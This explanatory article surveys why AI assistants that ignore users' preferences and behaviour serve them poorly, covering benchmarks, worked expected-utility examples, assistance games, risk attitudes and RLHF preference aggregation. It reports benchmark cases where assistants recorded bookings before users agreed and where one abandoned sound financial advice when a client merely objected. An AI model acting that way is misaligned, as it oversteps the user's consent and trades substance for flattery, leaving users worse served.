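# AI assistants that ignore their users' preferences and behaviour: what it costs people and how assistants can adapt

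## What it means for an assistant to ignore its user

AI assistants take requests in ordinary language and act on them by searching, writing, booking and buying for the user. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, define them as artificial agents that plan and carry out sequences of actions on a user's behalf, "in line with the user's expectations". Computer scientists have long asked how much such a program needs to know about its user. Rich (1979), in *User Modeling via Stereotypes*, explored how a computer could treat its users as individuals.

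Suppose two people each type "book me a flight to Lisbon". One is a student who will put up with a dawn departure and a night on an airport bench to save money. The other is travelling with a toddler and would gladly pay more to fly direct in the middle of the day. An agent that searches every airline without error and buys the lowest fare has completed the task both times. The student is pleased, but the parent faces a miserable trip. Their request is underspecified, meaning that several different results would satisfy it as worded, but the user would not like them equally. Better searching will not help the parent, because the agent lacks information about the parent.

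The agent can also fail the parent by showing a summary with the nine-hour stopover on the fourth line, asking whether to go ahead, and taking the "yes" as informed agreement. This assumes the parent read the whole summary, which someone holding a toddler may not have done.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded similar cases in *PersonaChatBench* when they gave 20 language models the same tasks with different simulated users. One simulated traveller wanted a flight and a rental car. Gemini 3.7 Flash found the best option for each and earned full marks for the task. But it recorded the car as a final choice in the same message that first described it, and the traveller objected, "I asked to see an option, not select it". The conversation scored zero on the user's needs. Kimi K3, on the same task, asked before recording and earned full marks on both scores. GPT-5.5 did worse on another trip,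 recording a $280 flight before the traveller had stated any preference. The traveller turned out to want a different airline and lounge access. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the cheapest plausible flight was a defensible reading of the request, and that the mistake was final only because their rules forbade changing a recorded choice.

### Wants, behaviour and knowledge

A user model is an assistant's representation of the person it serves. It may include the user's preferences, meaning how they rank outcomes or ways of being helped, whether or not they have ever said so. It may also include how the user behaves, such as how much information they volunteer, whether they answer questions and whether they object to mistakes. And it may include what the user knows, such as whether the parent realises that the cheapest fare excludes a suitcase.

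An assistant can meet a user's preferences and still fail to adapt to their behaviour. In one medical consultation that Deng and colleagues staged, GPT-6 Sol talked to an informed patient who volunteered a full history and to a private, hurried novice with the same condition. It gave both everything they asked for and got full credit for meeting their needs, but it covered 69% of the points a good consultation should raise with the informed patient and 27% with the novice. Understanding the novice's preferences perfectly would not have closed that gap, because the assistant needed to allow for what such patients leave out.

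Zhou and Sun (2025), in *The Quest of User-Effective AI Agents*, describe the difficulty as planning under uncertainty. An agent already has to work around hidden facts about its surroundings, such as where the fault in a program is. When it works with a person, that person's goals, beliefs and preferences are hidden too. These also change. The survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) notes that the same user's preferences vary between tasks and situations (the parent, travelling alone next month, may want the cheap flight). It also lists as an open problem how to tell which facts about a user matter to a given decision.

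### People in general and one person

Any program that people use contains some assumptions about them, even if only that they can read its menus. Rich (1983), in *Users are individuals*, distinguished a model of the "canonical", or typical, user from models of individual users, and argued that people often vary too much for a single model to be enough. Her earlier work on stereotypes had offered a middle option, in which the program uses a little information to assign a person to a type, then makes many uncertain guesses about them based on that type.

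*Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) makes the same distinction for a neural network that learns to predict the behaviour of simple artificial agents. The network learns a general theory of mind from all the agents in training, then learns what is specific to a new agent by watching it. In statistical terms, the general theory is a prior, the belief held before any evidence about the new agent, and the agent-specific knowledge is a posterior, the belief after that evidence. Some recent assistants are built in this order. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) first trains one assistant on a synthetic population, without building in anyone's priorities, and then steers it towards a single user.

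A flight-booking assistant might hold assumptions such as these:

| | People in general | This person |
|---|---|---|
| Wants | Travellers usually dislike long stopovers | She has paid extra to fly direct on every past trip |
| Behaviour | People leave details out and accept the first decent offer | He ignores questions but corrects mistakes at once |
| Knowledge | Many travellers do not know which fares exclude a suitcase | She works for an airline |

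Evidence that assistants benefit from training on how people in general behave is easy to mistake for evidence that they benefit from adapting to individual users. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one assistant with different user simulators, which are programs, usually language models, that play the user's part. They changed only the simulator. In a study with 283 human participants, the copy trained with a simulator fitted to real people's messages beat the original assistant in 58% of comparisons. The copy trained with a language model merely told to act like a user won 51%, which is indistinguishable from chance. A more realistic simulation of how people in general write and react therefore produced a better assistant. But neither copy had any information about the particular participant,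 so the result does not support personalisation, which means letting what is known about one user change what the assistant does for that user.

### How training and testing average over people

Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the user. The dawn flight has high utility for the student and low utility for the parent. Researchers cannot measure utility directly, so each study uses a substitute, such as a satisfaction rating, task success or how much a pupil learned. A policy is the rule, usually learned, that maps what the assistant has observed to what it does next. If nothing the assistant has observed distinguishes the student from the parent, it has to treat them alike, however capable it is.

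Developers commonly train assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They show people pairs of answers to the same request and ask which is better. They then train a reward model to give the chosen answers higher scores, and adjust the assistant until its own answers score well. In standard RLHF, the reward model receives the request and the answer but no information about who judged them. If six in ten judges prefer a long answer to a short one, the long answer gets the higher score, and the assistant learns to give long answers to everyone.

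Tests of assistants also average over users. In τ-bench, which is widely used, a language model plays the customer of a shop or an airline and the assistant plays the service agent. The agent passes if the database ends in the one expected state and the customer has received the required information. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) argue that such tests often treat users as a homogeneous group. They put real people in the customer's place and used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as the agent. It succeeded on 45.2% of the shop tasks for American participants overall, but the rate was 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

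Newer models still have this problem, at least with simulated users. Deng and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra completed 94.7% of customer-service tasks for self-doubting customers and 72.0% of the same tasks for customers who ask for reasons. Across the models they tested, 43.8% of the coding conversations that produced a working program left at least one expressed need partly or wholly unmet. Training on task success alone may make the problem worse. When Zhou and Sun trained an open model this way, its score for respecting unfamiliar preferences (reply in Italian, use no commas) fell from 69.8% to 48.2%. A version also rewarded for asking good questions and following preferences scored 87.7%, though language models played the users in this study too.

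### The claim and its rivals

The claim that ignoring users harms them concerns two equally capable assistants doing the same tasks for the same people. One acts on an accurate user model, while the other relies on a sensible default and the user's own words. The claim is that people served by the second end up worse off, by their own utility, even after counting the time the first spends on questions and the damage from its wrong guesses. One version is about preferences, where the assistant treats people who want different things alike. The other is about behaviour, where it assumes that people act and respond in ways they do not. Either version could be true without the other. Both would be false if careful comparisons found that people did no worse with the second assistant.

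A good default plus clear instructions may be enough, which is one reason to doubt the claim. Many requests have the same best answer whoever makes them. In *Behavior Latticing* (2026), a model therefore rates each task from 0 to 1 by how much deep knowledge of the user would change the response, and the personal assistant switches on only above a threshold. When the answer does depend on the user, the user can state their preferences. In the recommendation experiments of *Beyond expert users* (2026), every model tested did well when it received the user's full preferences at the start. But when the user began with less to say, no model matched that performance through conversation, and according to *iPrefBench* (2026), real requests are rarely complete.

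The assistant could then ask. *Deciding by Default*, a law-review article on the default rules that institutions set for people, weighs the burden of making decisions against the harm from errors. It concludes that a single default saves effort and works well in complex, unfamiliar matters, but that making people choose may be best where they want to choose and their situations differ. By that reasoning, asking the parent one question, "direct or cheap?", is worth the effort, but asking twenty would bother the parent more than the stopover would. The assistant can also infer other preferences from an answer. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) models a user's preferences mathematically as a list of yes-or-no features that tend to go together, so learning one improves the guess about the rest. For example, a person who saves money on the hotel probably wants to save money on the flight.

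Asking and inferring are therefore complementary as often as they are alternatives, and *iPrefBench* tests phone-operating agents on both. A good agent infers the user's usual restaurant from past bookings and asks only for what it can't look up, such as the time and party size. Current systems need training to do this. When Zhou and Sun replaced precise task descriptions with vague ones, an agent's accuracy score dropped from 64.5 to 44.1. Letting the untrained model ask questions did not help, but training it to ask nearly restored the score. To show that asking beats inferring, researchers would need an assistant that asks well, keeps no model of the individual, and still does as well as one that infers.

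A deeper objection is that preferences are the wrong target, because the user may not have formed them yet. *AcCoRD* (2026) includes preferences that even the user doesn't know about until something in the conversation brings them out, so direct questions can't elicit them. The parent may not realise that a night flight suits a sleeping child until they see the timetable. *Beyond expert users* argues that assistants should help people construct preferences. Its results fit this argument, since the user's past ratings barely improved recommendations, while full descriptions of the items under discussion improved them substantially.

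Even when a preference exists, it may be a poor guide to the person's interests. In a finance case from Deng and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra recommended a put option, a contract that gains value when a price falls. The client challenged the recommendation without offering any new facts, and Astra backed down. Its score against the experts' criteria fell from 64.8 to 53.4, but it received full credit for meeting the client's needs. The experts' answer was only one reference point, so the case does not prove the revised advice wrong. It does show that a measure of satisfied needs can stay at its maximum while the substance of the help gets worse. Gabriel and colleagues argue more broadly that an assistant owes something to society and to its developers as well as to its user.

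### What different kinds of evidence can settle

A theorem can show that a single policy must fall short for somebody, given assumptions about what people want and how they choose. It doesn't show whether real people fit those assumptions or whether the loss is large enough to notice. Experiments that change only one factor, as Suh and colleagues did, are the best way to establish a cause, but they establish it only for the factor, tasks and participants tested.

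Simulated users let researchers run the same task repeatedly while changing only the user, which no trial with people allows. But the results describe only the simulator until someone checks them against people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, did so on τ-bench with 451 people and 31 simulators. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators, which tended to be more polite and to give more information at once. Automatic scoring also often disagreed with people, who judged a third of the officially successful conversations to be failures or only partial successes and 70.6% of the official failures to be successes.

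Checking the simulators is itself unreliable. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten faults in simulated users, such as a changed goal or a willingness to approve broken work, and found that three existing sets of checks each caught five or six. They also found that a simulated population can resemble real users in aggregate even when an individual in it pursues the wrong goal. Such a simulator might still be good enough for testing assumptions about people in general, but it would be nearly useless for testing whether an assistant had understood one person.

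Trials with real people test the claim most directly, but most are short and many rely on role-play. The people who played τ-bench's customers, for example, were following written instructions and had no real travel plans at stake. Records of everyday use have real stakes and run for months, but the users are self-selected. People who switch on an assistant's memory, which stores information about them for use in later conversations, probably differ from those who leave it off. Incidents in which adapting to a user did harm show that such harm can happen, and sometimes how it happens, but not how often.

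## Theory: what knowing one user is worth

An assistant that might be able to help can act, ask the user or do nothing. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, showed how to choose between these options by expected utility, the average utility of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. His test case was LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read the email a user had just opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, asked whether the user wanted one, or did nothing.

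The rule needs a utility for each combination of what the assistant does and what the user wants. Suppose an assistant sees an email about a conference in Lisbon and could book the only flight that fits. The booking is worth 10 if the user wants to go and −10 if not. Doing nothing is worth 0. A question costs the user 2 in time and irritation, so asking is worth 8 if the answer is yes and −2 if it is no. If *q* is the probability that the user wants to go, the expected utilities are:

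- book: 10*q* − 10(1 − *q*) = 20*q* − 10
- ask: 8*q* − 2(1 − *q*) = 10*q* − 2
- leave alone: 0

The assistant should do nothing when *q* is below 20%, ask when it is between 20% and 80%, and book when it is above 80%. An assistant that could not ask should book whenever *q* is above 50%, so being able to ask makes an assistant more cautious about acting.

The thresholds depend on the situation. If the ticket is non-refundable and an unwanted booking costs 30 instead of 10, the assistant should ask unless it is 93% sure. In LookOut's case, Horvitz notes that an unwanted calendar window is worse for someone absorbed in other work, which raises the threshold for acting, and less of a nuisance on a large screen, which lowers it. The threshold is also lower for a user in a hurry, who loses more when the program fails to help. LookOut came with default utilities, but users could enter their own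 or set the two thresholds directly. When LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it did part of the job by opening the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user.

### The price of a question

The case of the student and the parent who both typed "book me a flight to Lisbon" is slightly different, because both certainly want a flight but the assistant doesn't know which one. Say that 60% of people who make this request want the cheap flight and 40% want the direct one. Booking the right flight scores 10, booking the wrong one scores −10, and asking first subtracts 2, as before. An assistant that books the cheap flight for everybody scores 10 six times in ten and −10 four times in ten, an average of 2. If it asks everybody, it averages 8. If it already knows what each traveller wants, it averages 10.

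Knowing the traveller is therefore worth 8 per booking compared with acting on the average, but only 2 compared with asking. If *p* is the probability that the assistant's best guess is right, booking on that guess yields 20*p* − 10 on average, which beats the 8 from asking only when *p* is above 90%. Below 90% the assistant should ask, and perfect knowledge would add 2 by making the question unnecessary. When *p* is high enough to book on the guess, perfect knowledge would add less than 2 by preventing the occasional mistake. So a user model is worth at most the value lost by asking the questions it saves, provided that the assistant can ask and that the answers are reliable.

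A study that compares a personalised assistant with one that can't ask the user questions could therefore find a gain close to 8. That would be a fair measure for a product that has no way to ask its users, but a large overestimate for a chat assistant, which can ask them directly.

The two conditions fail often enough to matter. The parent may be on a flight and unreachable when the fare is about to rise, and then knowing what the parent wants is worth the full 8. Answers can also mislead: a traveller who does not realise that the cheapest fare excludes a suitcase may say "cheap" and later regret it. If one answer in five points to the wrong fare, asking yields 4 instead of 8, and an accurate user model is worth 6. The assistant also has to be good at asking, and Zhou and Sun's untrained agent was not.

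The burden of asking also grows with the number of decisions. A trip involves a seat, a bag, a hotel and a transfer as well as a fare, and the same person will travel again next month. An assistant can reduce this burden by asking once and storing the answer, but it has then begun to build a user model. The bound of 2 applies to each decision for which the assistant would otherwise have to ask, so a stored preference that settles fifty decisions could be worth up to 100.

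### When past choices can replace the question

An assistant can also learn without asking. LookOut kept the messages its user opened and labelled each one by whether the user went to the calendar soon afterwards. It could retrain on these examples on a schedule the user chose.

Suppose that travellers who prefer the cheap fare pick it 90% of the time, and that travellers who prefer to fly direct pick the cheap fare 20% of the time, perhaps when money is short. The assistant starts with a 60% probability that a traveller prefers the cheap fare, then sees one past cheap booking. Of all travellers, 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% prefer the cheap fare and book it, while 0.4 × 0.2 = 8% prefer to fly direct but book the cheap fare. The probability that this traveller prefers the cheap fare is therefore 54/62, or 87%. That is below the 90% threshold for acting without asking, so the assistant should still ask.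 A second cheap booking raises the probability to 97%, so the assistant should then act.

| Past bookings | Share of travellers with this record | Chance of preferring cheap | Utility of booking the likelier fare | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 60% | 2.0 | Ask (8) |
| One cheap | 62% | 87% | 7.4 | Ask (8) |
| One direct | 38% | 16% | 6.8 | Ask (8) |
| Two cheap | 50% | 97% | 9.4 | Book cheap |
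| One of each | 24% | 46% | 0.8 | Ask (8) |
| Two direct | 26% | 2% | 9.5 | Book direct |

A single past booking is worth nothing here, although it changes the assistant's belief a lot. Whichever fare the traveller chose, the assistant should still ask, so it gets the same 8 as an assistant with no record. Information about a user has value only when it could change what the assistant does, and two past bookings can. An assistant that has two, and asks only the travellers with mixed records, averages 9.1. This gain of 1.1 is a little over half of the 2 that perfect knowledge would add.

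Despite the average gain, the assistant picks the wrong fare for about 2% of all travellers without asking them. Most of these travellers prefer direct flights but happened to book cheap ones twice. They would have been better off with an assistant that had no memory and asked them.

The calculation also assumes that the two bookings are independent evidence. If the user made both during the same month of unpaid leave, the second adds little to the first. It also assumes that the 90% and 20% figures are correct. If people who prefer direct flights booked the cheap flight 60% of the time instead of 20%, two cheap bookings would justify only 77% confidence, and an assistant still using the 20% figure would book when it should have asked.

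### Assistance games

So far the traveller has only answered questions and made bookings, but people who know an assistant is learning from them may behave differently. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed a model that allows for this, and later papers call it an assistance game.

The game has two players, a human and a robot, which may be software. Both players' actions affect the state of the world. The reward depends on the state, both players' actions and a parameter, θ, that represents what the human wants. The game starts with a randomly drawn state and value of θ. Only the human sees θ, but both players know how likely each value was. At every step, both players choose an action, observe the other's and receive the same reward. Later rewards may count for less than earlier ones. A solution is a pair of policies, one for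 each player, that maximizes the expected total reward.

In the flight example, θ is either "cheap" or "direct", and the 60% is the robot's starting belief about it. The robot learns about the human, and the human teaches the robot, whenever doing so raises the reward that both receive, so neither has to be instructed to.

Games in which several players hold private information are extremely hard to solve in general, but this one is easier because θ is the only private information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the game reduces to a planning problem for a single agent that cannot see part of the state, known as a partially observable Markov decision process. They also prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies that depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ. In the traveller example, the robot can therefore keep its 97% belief and forget the two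 cheap bookings that led to it.

*A decision-theoretic model of assistance*, by Fern and others, had already described a robot that helps a person with a hidden goal, but it treated the person as part of the robot's surroundings. The 2016 paper made the person a player in a game with the robot, which gives her a reason to teach it. In its example, a human wants some mixture of paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. She goes first and can make two items: two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

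Suppose θ is 0.49, so she likes staples very slightly more. If she thinks only of her own turn, she makes two staples and earns 1.02. A robot that expects people to act this way learns only that θ is below one half. It guesses 0.25 and makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she instead makes one of each, she earns 1.00 on her own turn, and the robot concludes that she is close to indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Making one of each is better for her whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. If only her own turn counted, it would be her best choice only when θ is exactly 0.5.

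A robot that assumes she is acting for her own immediate benefit would be wrong about her across that whole range. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to break the assumption that people simply demonstrate what they like best. They also tested the idea in a simulated grid world, with a computer playing the human and 500 randomly drawn sets of preferences. The robot learned the reward more accurately from demonstrations planned to be informative than from demonstrations that only collected the reward.

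The model's assumptions do not hold for real users. It assumes that the human knows θ exactly and that θ never changes, so it does not cover the parent who sees the timetable and discovers a liking for night flights. The optimal pair of policies also requires the two players to agree on a plan before the game starts, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that programming the human in this way is infeasible.

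Solutions are also still hard to compute. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that planning over the robot's beliefs is still too slow to do while the robot is helping someone. It gives an exact solution for cases where a single step can settle the robot's uncertainty. The choice between a cheap and a direct flight could be such a case, if one honest answer settles it. *AssistanceZero* (2025), which trains an assistant by solving a larger game, says that most earlier games were small grids with about ten or fewer possible reward parameters.

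*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies how a human and an assistant can agree on a plan over many rounds when each follows its own learning algorithm. It compares their total reward with a benchmark of about 63% of what the best joint plan would have earned. Over *T* rounds, the shortfall grows no faster than *T* to the power of three quarters, apart from logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. That average shrinks faster, in proportion to one over the square root of *T*, if the two share a code beforehand that links sequences of human actions to assistant policies. These guarantees cover only pairs in which the human also follows the learning algorithm, which someone booking a holiday won't do.

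### Learning while helping

A simpler design has one part of the system work out what the user wants and another part act on the result. Shah, Freire and colleagues argue in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020) that a system that does both together can do better. Shah explains the argument on the podcast TalkRL.

His main example is a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. All three pies need the same crust, so the robot can make the crust, wait for Alice to come home, ask her about the filling and finish the pie. A system that must finish learning before it acts cannot form this plan. It either guesses the filling or waits until she returns to make the crust.

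Planning and learning together also helps a robot choose its questions. A robot whose only task is to learn Alice's preferences has reason to ask what colour she would paint the house, since the answer is a fact about what she wants. A robot that knows what it is likely to do next can leave that question until it might need the answer. It can also learn from Alice in the middle of a task. When she starts collecting ingredients, it can infer that she is baking and fetch the mixing bowl, whereas a robot with a separate learning stage could not help until the next time she baked.

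The flight example gives a rough idea of how much is at stake. An assistant that always asks for the preference before booking earns 8, even with travellers who have already made two cheap bookings, for whom booking at once would earn 9.4. If the parent is in a meeting, asking now might reduce the payoff by 6. Booking the popular fare then yields 2 and asking now yields 4. If waiting an hour reduces the payoff by only 1, waiting and then asking with the usual deduction yields 7, but only an assistant that can plan a future question can find that option.

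Formally, learning first and acting second is a special case of assistance, in which the game has a communication phase followed by an action phase. An optimal assistant can't do worse than a system that learns and then acts, because it could always choose to behave the same way. But as Shah says, the paper compares agents that are already optimal and doesn't address how to build them. An imperfect assistant that combines learning and acting could easily do worse than a well-made system that separates them. The comparison also concerns how an assistant behaves once it is in use. Developers could train either kind with human feedback, so the result is not an argument against RLHF as a training method.

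Shah's 2020 dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, gives another reason to keep learning while acting. A robot can learn a good deal from how people have left their surroundings. An intact vase on a table suggests that somebody wants it intact. But a robot that only maximised the preferences it inferred this way would tend to leave everything as it was, because it would treat the present arrangement as what people wanted. Shah proposes treating the inference as a starting belief that the robot revises as it interacts with the person. An assistant that has seen only the parent's bookings from before the toddler was born likewise needs to be able to revise what it inferred from them.

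### Attitudes to risk

The calculations above use only averages. Two people can agree about how good each outcome is and how likely it is, yet still want different decisions. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) gives the example of Nate and Kate, who are each planning a dinner. Both value a fashionable restaurant more than twice as highly as a mediocre one. The fashionable restaurant takes no reservations, and both think they have a 50% chance of getting a table there. Both are certain of a table at the mediocre one. If the two dinners are worth 10 and 4, the gamble has an expected utility of 5 and is the better choice on average. Nate takes the gamble, but Kate would rather be safe and books the mediocre restaurant. An assistant that knew only how much they liked each restaurant would choose the wrong one for either Nate or Kate.

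Options with the same average payoff can still differ greatly. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare a coin toss that wins 10 or loses 1 with another that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Both have an expected utility of 4.5, but few people would be indifferent between them.

An assistant can often account for a user's preferences by using better utility numbers. For instance, a parent who gives the wrong fare double weight has a loss of 20 instead of 10, so the assistant should ask until it is 93% sure instead of 90%. One could explain Kate's case the same way, by supposing that she values certainty and so values the second restaurant more than she admits. But no set of utilities for the outcomes can account for a pattern that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and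 a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Removing an 89% chance of $1 million from both options in the first pair leaves the second pair, so someone who maximised expected utility would have to choose the same way both times.

Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude from this and later research that most people are at least somewhat averse to risk in most situations. At 92% confidence, booking has an expected utility of 8.4 and asking has 8, so the rule for when to ask favours booking. But asking guarantees the traveller 8, while booking carries an 8% chance of a miserable trip, so a risk-averse person could reasonably prefer to be asked. An assistant that books for this person has misjudged how they want to be helped, even if the fare turns out to be right. LookOut's adjustable thresholds gave users a crude way to express their attitude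 to risk without having to quantify it.

How far an assistant should copy its user's attitude to risk depends on what kind of assistant it is. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish proxy agents, which represent a user and should take risks as that user would, from off-the-shelf tools, whose developers should fix or tightly limit the risks they take. A personal travel assistant looks like a proxy, while the case for limits is stronger for an assistant that invests savings. A user's attitude to risk is also difficult to learn. Clatterbuck and colleagues review ways to measure it and warn that choices between hypothetical gambles do not predict what people do with real ones, and that different methods give inconsistent results for the same person. Because an assistant can ask about risk but cannot rely on the answer, a good user model can be worth more than the trouble of asking.

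### When a different ranking helps

*Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) proves that an assistant can serve a user better when it ranks the options differently from the user. The assistant acts as a curator that narrows a long list to a short one, and the user makes the final choice. The user has a true ranking but sometimes misreads it.

In the paper's example, Alice chooses among three routes, and only the best one is of any value to her. Her true ranking is route 1, route 2, route 3. Left to herself, she picks route 1 in 90% of cases and mistakes route 2 for the best in the other 10%. She never mistakes route 3 for the best. An assistant could instead show her only two of the routes. If it shares her true ranking, it offers routes 1 and 2, and she picks route 1 in 90% of cases, as before, because she can still confuse the two. If it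 ranks route 3 above route 2, it offers routes 1 and 3, and she picks route 1 every time. The assistant whose ranking differs from hers therefore helps her more.

In the general version the curator is noisy too. Song and colleagues compare a curator that orders two items as the user would with one that reverses them but is otherwise identical. If the two items are the ones she values least, the curator that reverses them serves her better. If one of them is her favourite, reversing them always hurts her. When only the favourite has any value, the ideal curator puts it first and then lists the rest from her worst option to her second best. Between these extremes, reversal helps when some other option is far more valuable than both reversed items, she is reasonably accurate, and the reversed items are well apart in her ranking. One such case has options worth 100, 2, 1 and 1. Reversal hurts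 when she is very inaccurate or when both items are close to the top.

Changing the numbers in the route example shows why. Suppose route 1 is worth 10, route 2 is worth 9 and route 3 is worth nothing. With Alice's original pattern of errors, the assistant that shares her ranking gives her 9.9 on average and the other gives her 10, so the second assistant's advantage almost disappears. If she picks at random from the routes on the screen, the first assistant gives her 9.5 on average and the second gives her 5, because a decoy helps only users who reliably reject it.

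The result is a counterexample to the idea that closer agreement with the user's ranking is always better, but it gives weaker support for ignoring the user. The curator has to get Alice's favourite onto the short list. If it did so only 85% of the time, she would succeed at most 85% of the time and would do better alone. To produce the benefit deliberately, a designer would also have to know which options she confuses, which is knowledge of her behaviour. An assistant without this knowledge could arrive at a helpful ranking by chance, but it could as easily arrive at a harmful one. The advantage also depends on Alice making the final choice, because an assistant that knew her favourite and could act alone would take route 1.

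One curator often serves many people, and the conditions may hold for some of them but not others. Song and colleagues say a curator achieves "uplift" when every type of user does better with it than alone. A curator can always maximise average utility by showing the same short list every time. But if 99% of users want one thing and 1% want the opposite, that list will suit the majority and may leave the minority worse off than with no assistant. In some settings, a curator that varies its list slightly at random achieves uplift where a more consistent one fails. The few users who want an option gain a lot when it occasionally appears, while the others mostly recognise it as irrelevant and skip it.

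## Theory: what one policy for everyone costs

Most assistants use one policy for all users. Developers usually train it with RLHF, using comparisons from many people whose preferences differ.

The training relies on a formula for how people choose, the Bradley-Terry model. It is a version of noisily rational choice, the assumption that people choose better options more often, with errors of a fixed mathematical form. If someone's utilities for answers X and Y are *u*(X) and *u*(Y), the probability that they choose X is

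σ(β(*u*(X) − *u*(Y))), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)).

The function σ rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when *t* is 0, so a person who values the two answers equally is equally likely to choose either. The temperature parameter, β, sets how strongly a difference in utility affects the choice. When β is 0, people choose at random, whatever their preferences. When β is very high, people almost always choose the answer they prefer, even if they prefer it only slightly.

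RLHF applies this formula to everyone's comparisons at once. The reward model has no information about who made each choice, so the scores are fitted as if one person had made them all. Each answer gets the score that makes the pooled choices most probable. The developer then trains the assistant to give answers that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as.

Suppose 60% of users value a detailed answer, X, at 0.6 and a brief one, Y, at 0.5. The other 40%, who may be reading on a phone, value X at 0 and Y at 1. With a β of 50, users almost always choose the answer they value more. The first group chooses X 99.3% of the time and the second almost never does, so X wins 59.6% of all comparisons. A single person would choose X that often if β times the difference in their utilities were 0.39, because σ(0.39) is 0.596. The actual product is 5 in favour of X for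 the first group and 50 in favour of Y for the second.

The reward model therefore describes someone who is nearly indifferent and leans towards X, although nobody in the population is like that. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call this person a "mythical" user. Training pushes the assistant towards the mythical user's favourite, X, which is a poor choice for the real users:

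| Policy | Utility for the 60% | Utility for the 40% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X for everyone | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Y for everyone | 0.5 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Each group's favourite | 0.6 | 1 | 0.76 |

The people who make the comparisons may also differ from the people who use the assistant. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that if the comparisons come from an unrepresentative group of contractors, the resulting policy optimises an implicit rule for combining those contractors' judgements, not society's preferences.

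### Bad aggregation and lack of personalisation

Standard RLHF loses 0.40 here compared with a policy that gives each group its favourite. Switching everyone from X to Y would recover 0.34 without any information about individual users. The remaining 0.06 requires the assistant to know which group a user belongs to. A study that compared a personalised assistant with a standard one could credit the full gain of 0.40 to personalisation, even though a better way of combining the same preference comparisons would have achieved most of it.

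In other populations the whole loss comes from not personalising. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an example with two equally common types of user and two answers. Each type values a different answer at 1 and the other at 0. Any policy that treats all users the same has an average value of one half, whatever mixture of the two answers it serves, while a policy that gives each type its preferred answer averages 1.

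The split between the two losses also depends on how one compares utility between people. The table treats the 40% as having much more at stake than the 60%. If each person's scale instead ran from 0 for their worst answer to 1 for their best, X for everyone would average 0.6 and Y for everyone 0.4, so the pooled reward model would have led to the better single policy. RLHF would still lose 0.4 compared with giving each group its favourite, but that entire loss would come from not personalising. We cannot tell from preference comparisons alone which scale is right.

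Some methods sort users into clusters and maximise the utility of the worst-off cluster instead of the average utility. With the original numbers, such a method would serve X about 45% of the time and Y about 55%, giving both groups a utility of roughly 0.55. Compared with serving Y to everyone, this raises the larger group's utility by 0.05 and lowers the smaller group's by 0.45.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

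With two answers, the pooled reward model prefers whichever wins more comparisons. With any number of answers, *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the reward model ranks them by Borda count, a rule from voting theory, if it has unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs. An answer's Borda count is its average probability of winning a comparison with another answer.

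Suppose the comparisons include a third answer, Z, which the 60% value at 0.4 and the 40% value at 0.5. The win rates, rounded, are then:

| Answer | Against X | Against Y | Against Z | Borda count | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.36 |
| Y | 40% | | 100% | 70% | 0.70 |
| Z | 40% | 0% | | 20% | 0.44 |

Y now has the highest count, so RLHF switches from X to Y, even though nobody has changed their mind about X or Y and Z is nobody's favourite. The switch happens to help in this case, but it shows that the assistant's behaviour can depend on which other answers the developer included in the comparisons.

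Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include who the person is, the instructions they were following and the errors they tend to make. The paper's main example is a hypothetical chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Its developer asks users, most of them from high-income families, which answers they find helpful. The high-income users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but some low-income students lose information they needed to work out how to pay for college.

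The Borda count gives this result because it uses where each person ranks an answer among the alternatives, not how much they gain from it. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that this can also be an advantage, since an assistant that catered to whoever had the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

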